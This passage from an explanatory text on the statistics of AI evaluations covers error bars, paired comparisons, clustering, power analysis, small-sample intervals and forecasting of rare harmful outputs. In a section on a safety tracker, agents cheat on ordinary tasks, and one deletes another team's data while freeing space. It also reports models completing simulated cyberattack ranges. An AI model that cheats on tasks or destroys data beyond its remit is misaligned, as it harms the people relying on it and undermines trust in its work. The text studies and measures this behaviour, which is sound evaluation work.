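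*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) accepts the narrower measure only in special cases, such as a driving theory test with published questions or a famous open problem. The narrower measure leaves out the variation that comes from the choice of questions. Suppose two models that never change their answers take a test of 100 true-or-false questions, and one gets 50 right and the other 52. Every rerun will give the same scores, so the second model is certainly better on these questions. But with a fresh set of 100, each score would typically move by about five questions, so a lead of two is little evidence that the second model knows more. This variation matters for the shop too, because hardly any customer will send one of its 200 test requests word for word.

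### Two standard errors for one score

The *standard error* of a score is its standard deviation over hypothetical repetitions of the test. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score. This assumes that the score's distribution is close to a bell curve, an assumption that fails for small benchmarks and for rates near 0% or 100%.

Let xᵢ be the agent's success probability on question i. As with any repeated scenario, the average of K independent runs has variance xᵢ(1 − xᵢ)/K. Write W for the mean of xᵢ(1 − xᵢ) over the n questions, the *within-question variance*. The average over all n questions then has variance W/(nK), so

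standard error for these questions = √(W/(nK)).

For the wider set, the questions are random draws too, so xᵢ itself varies. Write B for the variance of xᵢ from question to question, the *between-question variance*. The average score on a randomly drawn question then has variance B + W/K, and n independent questions give

standard error for the wider set = √(B/n + W/(nK)).

When every run either passes or fails, B + W equals p(1 − p), where p is the average success probability. With one run per question, the second formula therefore reduces to √(p(1 − p)/n), the formula for draws from an urn.

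Suppose that the shop's 200 requests have B = 0.10 and W = 0.12, which fits an average of 67%.

| Runs per question | Standard error, these 200 questions | Standard error, wider set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 points | 3.3 points |
| 2 | 1.7 points | 2.8 points |
| 5 | 1.1 points | 2.5 points |
| 10 | 0.8 points | 2.4 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.2 points |

More runs per question can make the middle column as small as the shop likes, but the last column never falls below √(B/n), or 2.2 points, unless the shop adds questions. With 400 questions and one run each, the standard error for the wider set is 2.3 points, which is slightly lower than with 200 questions and ten runs each and takes a fifth as many runs.

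*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim et al., 2025) turns this into a rule for allocating a fixed number of runs, nK. Since W/(nK) is then fixed too, the evaluator should use as many different questions as possible. With the shop's variances and 400 runs, the standard error for the wider set is 3.6 points with 100 questions run four times each, and 10.1 points with ten questions run 40 times each. The rule leaves out the cost of writing questions, which for a realistic agent task may well exceed the cost of running it.

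Treating the 2,000 runs from 200 questions as independent results gives a standard error of 1.0 point, less than half the correct figure for the wider set. Mustahsan and colleagues give a formula that pools the runs this way early in their paper, but the formula behind their budget rule correctly separates the two variances.

NIST compared the methods using results from 22 leading models on three benchmarks (GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite). The usual method divides the standard deviation of the question results by √n. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, this produced much wider intervals for benchmark accuracy than necessary, because it included uncertainty from sampling questions even though benchmark accuracy covers a fixed set of questions. The same method was valid for generalized accuracy, and repeated runs narrowed the intervals.

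### Estimating the two variances

An evaluator needs at least two runs per question to tell B from W. W is easier to estimate. The evaluator computes the variance of the K results on each question, dividing by K − 1, and averages these variances over the questions. A popular alternative uses only the variance of the K total scores, but this discards most of the information. In an example by Wang with 100 questions and five runs, the estimate from the five totals had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from individual questions. The per-question method assumes that chance affects each question separately. If a slow server spoils a whole run, only the totals will show it.

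Estimating B takes a correction. The averages for individual questions differ partly because the questions do and partly because K runs are a small sample, so their variance is too large by about W/K:

estimate of B = variance of the question averages − (estimate of W)/K.

The correction matters most when comparing similar models, where the real differences from question to question are small. Wang tested this on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, with five runs per problem. Without the correction, the estimated between-question variance of the difference between two models was off by about 70%, and adding questions did not reduce the error.

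### Questions that come in groups

The formula for the wider set assumes that the evaluator drew each question independently. Often they come in groups instead, such as ten questions about one newspaper article. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, the starting point for much of this literature, borrows a remedy from the social sciences, the *clustered standard error*:

clustered standard error = √[SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)].

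Here SE is the ordinary standard error, sᵢ is the score on question i, s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions from the same group. If a model tends to get whole groups right or wrong, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If scores within a group are unrelated, the products roughly cancel.

Miller computed both versions for Anthropic models on three benchmarks.

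| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP, reading comprehension | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| RACE-H, reading comprehension | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| MGSM, school mathematics in several languages | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 |

Precision depends on the square of the standard error, so DROP's 9,622 questions give only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. The small change for RACE-H shows that the number of groups alone doesn't determine how much precision is lost.

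When every group has m questions and scores in the same group have a correlation of ρ, the variance is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as large as without groups. If the shop had produced its 200 requests by writing 40 stories in five versions each, and ρ were 0.5, the variance would triple. The standard error with ten runs per question would rise from 2.4 points to 4.1.

None of this affects benchmark accuracy, because once the questions are fixed it doesn't matter how the evaluator came by them.

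Miller uses the method to criticise the error bars in Meta's report on its Llama 3 models. The intervals for reading-comprehension tests are probably too narrow, because Meta did not account for the groups. Other intervals are too wide, because Meta applied the pass/fail formula to scores that include partial credit.

### Comparing two systems on the same questions

To compare two agents, A and B, the shop could calculate a standard error for each and combine them as √(SE_A² + SE_B²). This formula is correct if each agent answered its own random selection of questions. If both answered the same questions, the result is usually too large, as it was for two agents tested on the same customers.

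Miller therefore recommends *paired differences*. The evaluator subtracts one agent's score from the other's on every question, which gives n differences dᵢ with an average of d̄, and then computes

paired standard error = √[Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n(n − 1))].

Even without shared random numbers, testing both agents on the same questions lowers the variance of the difference between their scores by 2C/n, where n is the number of questions and C is the covariance of the agents' success probabilities across questions. The reduction is larger when the same questions tend to be hard for both agents.

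Suppose both of the shop's agents have B = 0.10 and W = 0.12, and their success probabilities have a correlation of 0.8. The table gives the smallest observed difference between their scores that would be significant at the 5% level for claims about the wider set.

| | One run per question | Ten runs per question |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions for each agent | 9.2 points | 6.6 points |
| Same questions, paired | 7.3 points | 3.5 points |

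Pairing or averaging alone moderately reduces the smallest detectable gap, and using both more than halves it. Wang finds a similar pattern for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For two models that each solve about half of the problems, the smallest detectable gap is 11 points with neither method, 8 points with either one, and 2 to 4 points with both.

Pairing makes no difference for benchmark accuracy, because the difficulty of the questions is not a source of chance. With ten runs per question, the standard error of the difference is 1.1 points on the shop's 200 requests and 1.8 points for the wider set. If the new agent scores three points higher than the old one, the difference is 2.7 standard errors by the first measure and 1.7 by the second. The shop can then say that the new agent is better on these requests, but not yet that it is better on customer requests in general.

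Grouping can also change the outcome of a comparison. Miller invents two models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on a mathematics test, and Dreadnought leads by about three points on a programming test and 2.7 on MGSM. Only Galleon's lead is significant, though a casual reader would favour Dreadnought for winning two of the three tests. On MGSM, the paired standard error is about 1.0 if the 2,500 questions are treated as independent, which would make Dreadnought's lead significant. Accounting for clustering raises the standard error to 1.7, so the lead could easily be due to chance.

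### What measurements added to Miller's advice

Miller advised evaluators to repeat runs but did not measure how much this would help on real benchmarks. Wang measured it using millions of question-level results from more than 100,000 pairs of models. In paired comparisons, the variation between runs was usually larger than the variation between questions, probably because most models are trained on similar data with similar methods and the same questions are hard for them, so pairing removes most of the difference in difficulty and leaves the randomness in each answer.

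One example uses the 500 coding problems in SWE-Bench Verified to compare two models during training. The difference between them was not meaningful in an unpaired analysis. In a paired analysis of one answer per problem, it was 1.7 standard errors, which is suggestive at best. Averaging the results over five consecutive training checkpoints raised it to 3.5 standard errors.

Wang also offers a rule of thumb for readers who have only the published scores. If two models each answered the same questions once, the standard error of the difference between their scores is roughly that of a single score, √(p(1 − p)/n). For two coding agents that each solve about 65% of SWE-Bench Verified, that is 2.1 points, so a lead of less than about four points could be due to chance. The rule holds on many benchmarks but fails on multiple-choice tests when models do little better than guessing.

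Miller warns against lowering the temperature to get tighter error bars. Suppose a model's success probabilities at temperature 1 are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on a set of true-or-false questions. Then the variance between questions (B) is 1/12 and the variance between runs (W) is 1/6. At temperature 0, the model always gives its likelier answer, so W falls to zero and B rises to 1/4. The total for a single run is 1/4 in both cases, but at temperature 0 repeated runs can no longer reduce it. Wang found the same shift on CRUXEval, a test about predicting what programs do. Most of the variation was between questions at temperature 0.2 and between runs at 0.8, with a similar total.

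Averaging over enough runs makes any consistent difference between models statistically significant, however small. Wang imagines one model that answers each of 100 true-or-false questions correctly 60% of the time and another that does so 61% of the time. Thousands of runs would show that the second is better. But if each model took a majority vote over many of its own answers, both would get nearly every question right. Evaluators should therefore decide beforehand how large a difference matters.

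### Planning the number of questions

*Power analysis* starts from that decision. The evaluator names the smallest difference worth detecting, δ, the tolerated rate of false alarms, and the power to detect a true difference of that size. For 5% false alarms and 80% power, Miller's formula is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + W_A/K_A + W_B/K_B) / δ².

The term ω² is the variance across questions of the difference between the two systems' success probabilities. K_A and K_B are the numbers of runs per question. An earlier test of similar systems can provide estimates of the variances.

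For the shop's two agents, ω² is 0.04. Detecting a three-point difference takes about 2,440 questions with one run each, or about 560 with ten runs each. The second plan needs fewer questions but more than twice as many runs in total. Solving the formula for δ gives the smallest difference that a test of fixed size can reliably detect. With 200 questions, that difference is 10.5 points with one run each and 5.0 points with ten. The shop should calculate this before paying for a test, because neither 200-question plan can reliably detect a three-point improvement.

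In his best-known example, Miller calculates that detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions, and he concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. The example assumes evenly spread success probabilities with a correlation of 0.5, which makes ω² equal to 1/12, but Miller mistakenly uses 1/9. The corrected answer is about 727. The example also assumes that W is zero, which is possible when an evaluator can read a model's probability for each multiple-choice answer, but not when an agent has to act. So 1,000 questions may be more than a multiple-choice benchmark needs, but too few for a test of agents.

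### Mixed models

Keller and colleagues propose a more ambitious method, the *generalized linear mixed model*. Other sciences use it routinely, but AI evaluators seldom do. A simple version describes the success probability x of one system on one question by

log(x/(1 − x)) = a + d,

where a is the system's ability and d is how easy the question is. The values of d come from a bell curve with an average of zero. If a = 1, the system succeeds 73% of the time on an average question, 27% on a hard one with d = −2, and 95% on an easy one with d = 2. The name "mixed" refers to the combination of a fixed quantity, a, with a random one, d.

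Software estimates the abilities of all the systems and the difficulty of all the questions from all the runs. Generalized accuracy is then the average of x over the bell curve of questions. In this example, if d has a standard deviation of 2, the average is about 65% rather than 73%, because hard questions lower the average more than easy ones raise it.

On GPQA-Diamond, the mixed model produced estimates similar to the plain averages but with narrower intervals, because it makes more assumptions. The simple version assumes that difficulty follows a bell curve on this scale and that each question is equally hard for every system after accounting for the system's ability. A question with a wrong answer key breaks the second assumption, because better systems will fail it more often. NIST notes that evaluators can partly check the assumptions against the data.

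Mixed models call for some caution because they are closely related to the models used in item response theory, which psychologists use to analyse exams. Wang cites two earlier studies in which the theory did not work well for language models, and suggests that large variation between runs is part of the problem. For a headline score, the plain formula with B and W is easier to defend, and a mixed model is a useful second analysis.

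Mixed models are more clearly useful for showing how questions and tasks differ within a benchmark. On GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions were the hardest for the 22 models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were a poor guide. In BIG-Bench Hard, models averaged about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether arguments are logically valid. They mostly got the same table questions right each time, but their answers to a given argument question changed more from run to run. Extra runs would therefore narrow the error bar more for the arguments than for the tables.

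### Intraclass correlation

A single number can summarise that contrast. The *intraclass correlation*, which medical researchers use to check whether repeated measurements agree, is the between-question share of the total variance:

intraclass correlation = B/(B + W).

For the shop's benchmark, the ratio is 0.10/0.22, or 0.45. It is 1 for an agent that always succeeds on some questions and always fails on the rest, and 0 for an agent with the same chance of success on every question.

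Mustahsan and colleagues measured the intraclass correlation by running agents 64 times per question on GAIA, a test of reasoning and tool use, and on 50 questions from FRAMES, which requires agents to combine information from several documents. They ran one expensive agent only eight times per question. The intraclass correlation ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES. On GAIA's hardest level, GPT-4o with web search scored 6.6% and had an intraclass correlation of 0.30, while GPT-5 with web search scored 44.2% and had one of 0.63.

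They conclude that an improvement in accuracy is trustworthy only if the intraclass correlation also rises. That goes too far, because a more accurate agent can be less consistent. Suppose an agent that always succeeds on half of the questions and always fails the rest is replaced by one that succeeds 90% of the time on every question. Accuracy rises from 50% to 90%, but the intraclass correlation drops from 1 to 0.

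A model with a higher intraclass correlation can still have a less stable score. GAIA's hardest level has 26 questions. From the published figures, the standard deviation of the score between single runs should be 4.1 points for GPT-4o and 5.9 for GPT-5. GPT-5's score varies more, even though its intraclass correlation is twice as high, because its success rate is near 50%, which leaves more room for chance than GPT-4o's rate near zero. As a proportion of the score, though, GPT-4o's variation is much larger.

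The intraclass correlation is still useful for planning, since a low value means repeated runs will help and a high value means the evaluator needs more questions. To judge the error in a score, readers need B and W themselves.

### Twenty-five scenarios, however many runs

A safety test from December 2026 shows how much the number of scenarios matters. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks and appears in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety results by the security company Gray Swan. For each of 20 models, the score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

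*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports scores from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The 25 scenarios take place in 11 software environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using.

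A model that cheats in every run of one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, whether Gray Swan runs each scenario five times or a hundred. That score is exact for these 25 scenarios, but as an estimate for the wider set of tasks on which an agent might cheat, it has a standard error of about 3.9 points, because it depends on whether the one scenario that triggers cheating happened to be included. If 4% of all possible scenarios were like that, a new random selection of 25 would contain none of them 36% of the time and two or more 26% of the time. Treating a hundred runs of each scenario as 2,500 independent results would give a standard error of 0.4 points, about a tenth of the correct figure.

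If the same model instead cheated in 4% of runs in every scenario, extra runs would add information, and five per scenario would give a standard error of 1.8 points. Real models probably lie between these extremes. For Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 4.1%, Faisal gives an interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. About 140 independent runs would produce a similar interval, however many runs Gray Swan made.

The effective sample size may be smaller still. Several scenarios share an environment, and a model that tampers with files in one scenario may also do so in others that share its environment. In that case, a standard error clustered by the 11 environments would be more appropriate.

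The large differences remain clear despite this uncertainty. Even if Gemini 3.8 Flash either always or never cheated in each scenario, the worst case for precision, its standard error would be under ten points, and its interval would run from about 44% to 82%. The smaller gap between Claude Opus 5.5 at 4.1% and Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0% is less certain. Because both models faced the same scenarios, a reader would need the paired difference for each scenario to assess that gap, rather than the two models' separate intervals.

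### The least a report should contain

Many benchmark papers give no error bars. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks at leading conferences and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The figure is somewhat uncertain because reviewers who read the same papers agreed only moderately across the whole questionnaire. The review also stops in 2024, before Miller's advice could have had much effect, and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

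Bean and colleagues also found that only 17.1% of the benchmarks used random sampling for any of their questions, a problem that is harder to fix with a formula. The standard error for the wider set of questions assumes a random draw from that set, so for most benchmarks it is unclear which set the error bar refers to. They give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that pupils take without a calculator. The exam uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score is a poor guide to how it copes with larger numbers, however small the standard error.

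Bean and colleagues recommend reporting the sample size, a justification of its statistical power, and the uncertainty of every main score. Miller also recommends reporting the number of groups and, for comparisons, the paired difference with its standard error and correlation. The list here combines these items with the split into B and W, filled in for the shop.

| What to report | The shop's entry |
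|---|---|
| What the score estimates | Success rate on written customer requests, of which these 200 are a sample |
| How the questions were chosen | At random from last year's chats, one request per customer |
| Size of the test | 200 questions, no groups, 10 runs each |
| Score | 67%, standard error 2.4 points (0.8 for these 200 questions alone) |
| Variance | 0.10 between questions, 0.12 within |
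| Comparison with the old agent | +3.0 points, paired standard error 1.8; correlation of success probabilities 0.8 |
| Smallest difference the test could reliably detect | 5.0 points, with 80% power and 5% false alarms |
| Data | Result of every run on every question |

The last row is the most valuable because a reader can use the individual results to recompute almost everything above it, account for groups the shop overlooked, or compare the agent with one the shop never tested. Wang could measure all those pairs of models only because other researchers had shared their results for each question.

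## Small samples and zero failures

An error bar that extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of a score works well for thousands of results, but it can be badly wrong for ten. For passes and failures, evaluators usually compute it as

p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n),

where p̂ is the observed rate in n runs. If the shop's agent refuses the refund in all of its first ten runs, p̂ is 1, the square root is zero, and the interval runs from 1 to 1. After ten failures it would run from 0 to 0. Taken literally, ten runs would have revealed the success probability exactly. An evaluator who based the three-valued verdict on this interval could pass an agent after one successful run, whatever the threshold.

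The formula relies on the *central limit theorem*, by which the average of many independent results follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, more closely as their number grows. Ten runs are too few for that when success is very likely. An agent with p = 0.95 succeeds in all ten about 60% of the time, and the formula then gives an interval from 1 to 1, which misses the true value. The nominal 95% interval therefore contains 0.95 in only about 40% of such tests. One failure in ten runs gives an interval from 0.71 to 1.09, which includes impossible probabilities above 1.

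### How often the usual interval misses

*Coverage* is the share of intervals that contain the true value. Measuring it requires knowing that value, so Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, used simulated tests. They drew 100 success probabilities at random between 0 and 1. For each probability, they generated 200 sets of results at each of four test sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for 80,000 simulated tests in total. They repeated the experiment five times.

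With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true value 92.5% of the time. For the same set-up, this coverage works out at about 77% with ten questions and 50% with three. Most of the shortfall comes from tests where every answer is right or every answer is wrong. With ten questions, if every success probability is equally likely, so is every score from 0 to 10, and two of those eleven scores (0 and 10) produce an interval of zero width.

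A popular alternative, the *bootstrap*, has the same weakness. It draws new samples from the observed results, with repeats allowed, and measures how much their averages vary. If all ten observed results are successes, every new sample is all successes too, so the averages don't vary. In the simulations, bootstrap intervals also fell well short of their stated coverage.

Bowyer and colleagues computed error bars for published results on a 20-question test of tool use and on the 15 problems of a 2025 mathematics competition. For some models the error bars had zero width, and for others they extended below 0% or above 100%.

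### Exact and Bayesian intervals

The Wilson interval, which the shop used for its verdicts, avoids the worst of this because it computes the standard deviation from each candidate p instead of from the observed rate. The *exact* interval, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, goes further and doesn't use a bell curve at all. Its upper end is the value of p at which an agent would do this badly or worse only 2.5% of the time. Its lower end is the value at which an agent would do this well or better only 2.5% of the time. For no successes in ten runs, the lower end is 0 and the upper end solves

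(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.025,

which gives p = 0.31.

A *Bayesian* interval starts from a *prior*, a probability distribution for what the evaluator believes about p before the test. The usual neutral prior treats all values between 0 and 1 as equally likely. With this prior, after s successes in n runs, the probability of each value of p is proportional to pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ, and the interval covers the middle 95% of that distribution. Given the prior, p has a 95% probability of lying in this interval. Many people wrongly interpret a confidence interval this way.

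| Method | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0 to 0 | 0.02 to 0.58 | 0.30 to 0.90 |
| Wilson | 0 to 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.60 | 0.31 to 0.83 |
| Exact | 0 to 0.31 | 0.07 to 0.65 | 0.26 to 0.88 |
| Bayesian, neutral prior | 0.002 to 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.61 | 0.31 to 0.83 |

The exact interval is the widest because its coverage is at least 95% for every possible p, and usually higher. Bowyer and colleagues consider it too cautious and recommend the Wilson or the Bayesian interval. That seems right for a leaderboard, but the guarantee may well be worth the extra width when a mistake could be dangerous.

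The simulation design favoured the Bayesian intervals, which did very well. The true success probabilities came from the same uniform distribution that the Bayesian method assumed, which guarantees average coverage of 95%. When Bowyer and colleagues tried other distributions, such as one in which most models do well, coverage was no longer perfect but generally stayed at least as good as that of the normal approximation.

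The Bayesian approach has a clearer advantage in complicated tests. When questions came in small groups, even intervals based on clustered standard errors had poor coverage, and only a Bayesian model that included the groups produced intervals with accurate coverage.

### The reply from large benchmarks

Bowyer and colleagues accept that the normal approximation works for benchmarks with thousands of questions. If a model answers 670 of 1,000 questions correctly, the approximation gives a 95% interval of 64.1% to 69.9%, and the Wilson interval differs by less than 0.1 percentage points at either end.

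But even with many runs, the bell curve is a good approximation only if there are a fair number of both successes and failures. With one failure in 1,000 runs, the usual interval for the failure rate, which relies on the bell curve, goes from below zero to 0.30%, whereas the exact interval goes up to 0.56%.

Large benchmarks also tend to yield small samples when people split the results by topic. FrontierMath has around 300 research-level mathematics problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems. Tests of difficult professional work are often small because they are expensive to make. A set of 510 annotated contracts cost an estimated two million dollars. The better intervals take one line of code and do no worse on large samples, so there is little reason to use anything else.

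### Three attempts in ten

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI agents can carry out cyberattacks from start to finish. One of its *cyber ranges*, or simulated networks, is "The Last Ones", which represents a company with about 20 machines. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the goal as stealing data from a protected internal database. The attack takes 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

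In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that this Anthropic model was the first to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts with up to 100 million tokens each. The exact 95% interval for its success probability is 7% to 65%. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model had completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts, which gives an interval of 26% to 88%.

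It would be easy to conclude that the model's success rate had doubled in a month. *Fisher's exact test* shows how weak the evidence for that is. Nine of the 20 attempts succeeded. If the version made no difference, those nine successes would be spread over the two groups of ten by chance, like red and black cards in a shuffled deck. The probability of a split at least as uneven as three and six is

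2 × (25,200 + 5,400 + 450 + 10) / 167,960 = 0.37,

where 167,960 is the number of ways to choose nine attempts out of 20. The terms in brackets count the ways in which the first version gets three, two, one or none of the successes, and the factor of 2 covers equally uneven splits in the other direction. Against three successes in ten, the later version would have needed nine to bring this figure below 0.05.

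A p-value of 0.37 doesn't show that the two versions are equally good, either. With a neutral prior for each version, the Bayesian probability that the later one has the higher success rate is about 90%. The later version also completed AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, while the first version could not complete it. If the first version also had ten attempts there, an exact test that combines both ranges gives a p-value of about 0.07. Epoch AI, a research group, also describes the later version as much stronger. So the improvement is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. Because the versions probably differ, it would be a mistake to pool their attempts and report "9 of 20" for Claude Mythos Preview, as that figure would describe neither version.

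AISI would need about 48 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 60% with Fisher's test. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the cost of a full-length attempt at roughly 85 dollars for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model. At that price, the 96 attempts would cost about 8,000 dollars. Mythos Preview may cost more, but the sum is small for a question that governments care about.

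### What ten attempts still establish

Three successes in ten are enough to prove that the first version could complete this range. Even if its success rate were at the lower limit of 7%, an attacker with ten independent tries would have an even chance of at least one success.

The number of completed steps also shows how far the failed attempts got. The first version completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, completed 16. The first version's three successful attempts account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it completed across all ten attempts, so its seven failures must have averaged about 18 steps, more than half of the attack.

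However, most of the lead over Opus 4.6 comes from the three completed attempts, since the failures averaged only about two steps more than Opus 4.6 did, so the two measures are not independent evidence. The ten attempts at 32 steps also don't amount to 320 separate trials, because an agent that gets stuck early never reaches the later steps. Treating the steps as separate trials would give the average a standard error of 0.8 steps. The correct figure is at least 2.2, the value it would have if all seven failures had stopped at the same point. A reader could calculate the interval properly from the step count of every attempt.

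More attempts at one range would provide little information about other networks, just as extra runs of 25 scenarios provide little about a 26th. AISI has few ranges, so it treats comparisons based on them as weaker evidence than comparisons based on its larger set of short tasks.

### Twelve out of twelve

By December, AISI had built a harder range, "Zero Energy", with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI reports in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, with their cyber safeguards switched off, and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the counts as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra.

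The exact interval for 12 of 12 is 74% to 100%, so GPT-6.2 Astra may fail one attempt in five. Unfinished runs also matter in samples this small. If GPT-6 Astra had one more run that did not finish, counting it as a failure would lower the lower bound of its interval from 72% to 62%.

The contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol is still clear. Even if that model had only two attempts, Fisher's test would give a p-value of about 0.01. Small samples can reveal very large differences, and about ten runs is reasonable for a test designed to detect one.

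Pass rates can't separate the two newer models, but other measurements might. GPT-6.2 Astra's median solution took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

### The bound after zero failures

Safety tests often aim for results that are all alike. The shop hopes to see no wrongful refunds at all, and after n clean runs it wants to know how high the failure rate could still be. Call that rate q. The probability of n clean runs in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of q at which such a streak would happen only 5% of the time:

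(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × log(1 − q) = −3.00. For small q, log(1 − q) is almost exactly −q, so

q ≈ 3/n.

With 59 clean runs, the precise limit is just under 5%, and with 299 it is just under 1%. (The upper end of the exact interval is higher, at about 3.7/n, because that method reserves half of the 5% for errors on the other side.)

The limit is an upper bound on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. After 59 runs without a failure, the true rate may be 4% or zero, and 59 runs are too few to distinguish these cases well. An agent that fails in 1% of runs will complete 59 runs without a failure only 55% of the time.

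If a run fails, the shop can't just replace it. To support a failure rate below 5%, it needs 93 runs if one fails and 124 if two fail. It has to choose one of these plans beforehand. If it starts with 59 runs and extends the test to 93 only when exactly one has failed, an agent with a failure rate of 5% will pass 7.5% of the time instead of 5%.

A lenient check also weakens the bound. If the check detects only 80% of wrongful refunds, 59 passes support a failure rate below 6.2% rather than below 5%.

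### Why repetition can't reach one in a million

The number of clean runs needed, and therefore the total cost, rises in proportion to the safety the shop wants to demonstrate. Bhardwaj's short tests cost about three cents per run, while GPT-6.2 Astra's median solution of Zero Energy cost 168 dollars.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | At 3 cents per run | At 168 dollars per run |
|---|---|---|---|
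| 5% | 59 | 2 dollars | 10,000 dollars |
| 1% | 299 | 9 dollars | 50,000 dollars |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 90 dollars | 500,000 dollars |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 90,000 dollars | 500 million dollars |

For long tasks, the cost alone rules out the last row. A large company could pay for three million short chats, but the result would still not support a failure rate of one in a million. Even if only one in 10,000 harmless chats raised a false alarm, someone would have to read 300 records. If the developer updated the model in the meantime, it would have to start the count again.

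The simulated customers are an even bigger obstacle, because the shop based their types on 1,000 past chats. By the same bound, a type of customer who never appeared in those chats could still make up 0.3% of all customers. If the agent always paid these people, it would fail 3,000 times in a million, no matter how many runs it passed with the simulated types.

Yet such rates matter at scale. A model that answers a billion requests a day and fails once in a million would fail a thousand times a day.

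### Forecasting from near misses

A test run with no failures does not show how close the system came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures this through each request's *elicitation probability*, the probability that the model responds with a particular harmful behaviour. An evaluator with access to the model's token probabilities can calculate the probability of a specific harmful answer in a single pass, even if that probability is one in a billion.

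The riskiest requests matter most, and larger collections of requests contain riskier ones. The method extrapolates how quickly the risk grows:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each request in a small test set, and keep the ten highest.
2. Convert each into a score, ψ = −log(−log p).
3. Fit a straight line, log(1/n) = aψ + b, where 1/n is the share of requests with a score of at least ψ.
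4. Extend the line to the number of requests expected after release, and convert the score back into a probability.

Suppose the riskiest request in 100 typically has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. On a straight line, it shrinks by a third each time the number of requests grows tenfold. The forecast is therefore 10⁻²·⁷, about 1 in 500, for the riskiest of 10,000 requests, and 10⁻¹·⁸, about 1 in 60, for the riskiest of 100,000. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, such as the highest flood in a century. It holds for many distributions, but not all.

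Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance, so the researchers could check forecasts from small samples against much larger ones. In 86% of forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000, the predicted risk of the worst request was within a factor of ten of the true risk.

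Across all sample sizes the share was 72%, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Many of these errors concerned tiny probabilities and would matter little in absolute terms, but a method whose forecasts are usually good and occasionally wrong by a factor of thousands needs a generous safety margin. The method was too optimistic in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the requests.

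Calculating the probability of one specific text leaves out other wordings of the same instructions. In a smaller experiment, the researchers therefore sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 requests and searched them for a telltale keyword. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst request would succeed in more than half of its attempts. This version is closer to a real test, but it needs many samples and can't measure very small probabilities. Neither version would be easy to apply to an agent that works for hours with tools.

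The forecasts also assume that requests after release come from the same distribution as those in the test, which is false if an attacker reads each refusal and rewrites the request. The experiments extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to much larger deployments, but going from 1,000 requests to a billion means extrapolating by six orders of magnitude from a line through ten points. They suggest continuing to measure after release, when real requests can replace some of the extrapolation and show whether the risk is rising faster than predicted.

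## From a test result to a capability claim

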